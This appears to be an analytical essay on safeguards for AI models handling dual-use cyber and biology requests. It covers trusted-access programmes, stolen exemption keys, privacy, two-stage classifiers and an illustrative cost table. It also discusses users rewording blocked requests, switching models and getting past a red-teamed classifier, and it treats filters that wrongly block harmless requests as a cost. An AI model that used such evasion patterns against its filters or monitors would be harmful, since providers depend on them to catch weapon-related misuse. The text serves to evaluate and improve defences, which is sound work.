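Liu, in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, describes applying to Anthropic's programme after enrolling in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Someone accepted into both programmes can easily switch when one model refuses, but the other company has also checked who they are. This kind of switch should worry a safety team much less than a move to an open model.

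Anthropic has the data to measure how blocks affect behaviour by comparing red teams that have been approved with those still on the waiting list. Two equally qualified teams may wait different lengths of time simply because reviewers are busy. If blocks drive people away or teach them to disguise their work, the team still waiting should use Claude less and reword more of its blocked requests. Comparing approved users with everyone else would be misleading, because people who go through a long application are unusually keen to use the product.

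### Exclusion, stolen accounts and privacy

The strongest complaint about verified access is that it favours people with institutions behind them. An independent researcher can get Defense Access but can't apply for Red Team Access, even with a client's written permission to break into its systems. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. It then needs further approval to use the programme for clients. Foreign researchers had to wait longer for Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's life-science programme doesn't admit individuals.

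Applying for verification through other companies' products has also been frustrating. In the forum thread *Cyber blocks*, a developer of security software reports that most prompts to Opus 4.8 in the code editor Cursor were blocked. Anthropic's form directed the developer to Cursor, which didn't yet have a way to apply. According to a reply in a second thread, *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, Cursor offered verification to enterprise teams but not to people on individual plans. Anthropic's current rules let users apply through an outside platform if it supplies a link.

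These requirements make impersonation harder, because a lone attacker can claim to be an independent researcher more easily than she can invent a year-old firm with certified staff. But they also exclude many of the users who can most easily switch to another model. An independent tester can start using an open model the same day, which an employee of a large bank usually can't do.

Giving people results instead of direct access may partly solve the problem. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower if users receive only a specific output, such as a suggested fix for a flaw. Anthropic's Claude Security product scans a customer's code with Mythos and returns a list of flaws and fixes, without letting the customer ask for an attack. This avoids the need to judge each user's purpose, but it helps only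 with tasks that already have a product. When Mythos scanning launched in August, it was open only to enterprise customers, so it didn't help the independent tester either.

Exemptions also give attackers a reason to steal accounts. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists the abuse of trusted users' exemptions among the ways an attacker might get help with a weapon. The company considered this unlikely, but it paid outside firms to watch for leaked keys, particularly from exempted organisations. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. In one case, criminals used a company's stolen key for about three weeks. Even the present seven-day limit would have hindered them, unless they could still get into the company to take each new key. Sharing inside an organisation is harder to control, because one approval on a Team plan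 covers every user, including colleagues who do no security work.

Privacy is the third concern. A company called Persona collects applicants' IDs and selfies, and Anthropic sets the rules for how long Persona keeps them. Anthropic also generally requires members to let it store their traffic so that people can review automated warnings. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as more surveillance in exchange for models without their filters. Security firms have a particular reason to hesitate, because their requests may describe flaws a client hasn't fixed yet. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an earlier application form, excluded organisations whose agreements forbid storage. Some of these organisations can now join for internal work, and Anthropic is building a system that would let eligible customers keep the data on servers they control.

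For safety, though, the surveillance is a large part of the appeal, because a provider that loosens a filter for a known user and keeps records of her activity may be better able to notice an attack than one that refuses her and has no further contact with her.

### A second look by another classifier

Verified access does little for a student whose question about snake venom accidentally triggers a filter. A *two-stage classifier* can help her without checking her identity. The first classifier uses little compute and checks every exchange, while a slower, more capable one examines only the exchanges that the first flags. The first can flag exchanges liberally, because a false flag affects users only if the second classifier repeats it.

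If the first stage costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of requests, then

average cost per request = c₁ + e × c₂

If the second stage uses 50 times as much computation as the first and handles 2% of requests, the average computation per request is twice that of the first stage alone and one twenty-fifth of what it would take to send every request to the second. Cunningham and colleagues' system, which flagged 0.05% of production traffic, works this way. The two-stage design and other improvements together reduced computation about 40-fold compared with their baseline, a single classifier.

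The system blocks a dangerous request only if both stages flag it, so the stages' sensitivities multiply. If the first catches 97% of dangerous requests and the second confirms 98% of those, the system catches about 95%. The second figure must come from requests that the first stage flagged, because a disguise that nearly gets past one classifier may well get past another.

The second look can also come after the model has answered. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic describes more powerful classifiers that search past traffic for signs that someone has bypassed the first filter. They can be slow because nobody is waiting for them. They can't take back an answer, but Anthropic expected an amateur weapon-maker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which leaves time to close the account. An honest user notices a false flag from such a system only if somebody acts on it.

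Anthropic had invited outsiders to attack an earlier classifier. Of 339 people who got past it on the first question, only four got past it on all eight. But Anthropic warned that the system it planned to release might be less robust than this test suggested, because it would use smaller classifiers and aim for a lower false positive rate.

### Three remedies on the same million requests

The screen in the earlier example checks a million requests, ten of them dangerous. On average, it stops 9.5 of the ten and wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless requests. Suppose a provider wants to cut those false flags to 2,000. Every assumption here is illustrative. The provider has three ways to make the cut.

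- **Higher threshold.** The provider demands stronger evidence before it blocks. If the scores of harmless and dangerous requests form two bell curves of equal width, cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.2% lowers sensitivity from 95% to about 86%.
- **Second-stage review.** A better classifier examines all the flags, clears 80% of the harmless ones and keeps 98% of the dangerous ones.
- **Verified access.** Approved professionals account for 80% of the false flags, and the provider stops blocking them. Attackers with stolen, shared or dishonestly obtained access send 5% of the dangerous requests that the screen would have stopped, and all of these get through.

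The last column gives the level to which displacement must fall for the remedy to prevent as much harm as the original screen. The calculation uses the earlier formula for the share of harm prevented, sensitivity × (1 − displacement), with 15% of dangerous activity assumed to have already moved to unscreened tools.

| Remedy | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests stopped, of 10 | Extra work | Break-even displacement |
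|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 9.5 | None | 15% |
| Higher threshold | 2,000 | 8.6 | None | 6.4% |
| Second-stage review | 2,000 | 9.3 | About 10,000 automated reviews | 13.3% |
| Verified access | 2,000 | 9.0 | Vetting and monitoring users | 10.5% |

On these numbers, the second stage is the best choice, and it remains better than the higher threshold as long as it keeps at least 91% of the dangerous flags. Verified access would be better only if approved accounts sent fewer than 2% of the dangerous requests that the screen would have stopped, and nobody outside the companies can say whether that is realistic.

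The ranking changes if many of the flags are deliberate. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 are blocks on toxicologists, red teams and other professionals that are correct under the policy. A second classifier that applies the policy correctly has to uphold all 5,000, so it can't reduce the total to 2,000. Verified access can lift those blocks. The provider would then do better to use the second classifier to clear mistaken flags and verified access to unblock the professionals.

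Raising the threshold takes the fewest resources of the remedies, but its safety case depends most on the theory that false flags weaken safety. It would be justified on safety grounds alone only if having fewer false flags brought more than half of the displaced dangerous activity back to the screened tool. For the second stage, only about a ninth would have to return.
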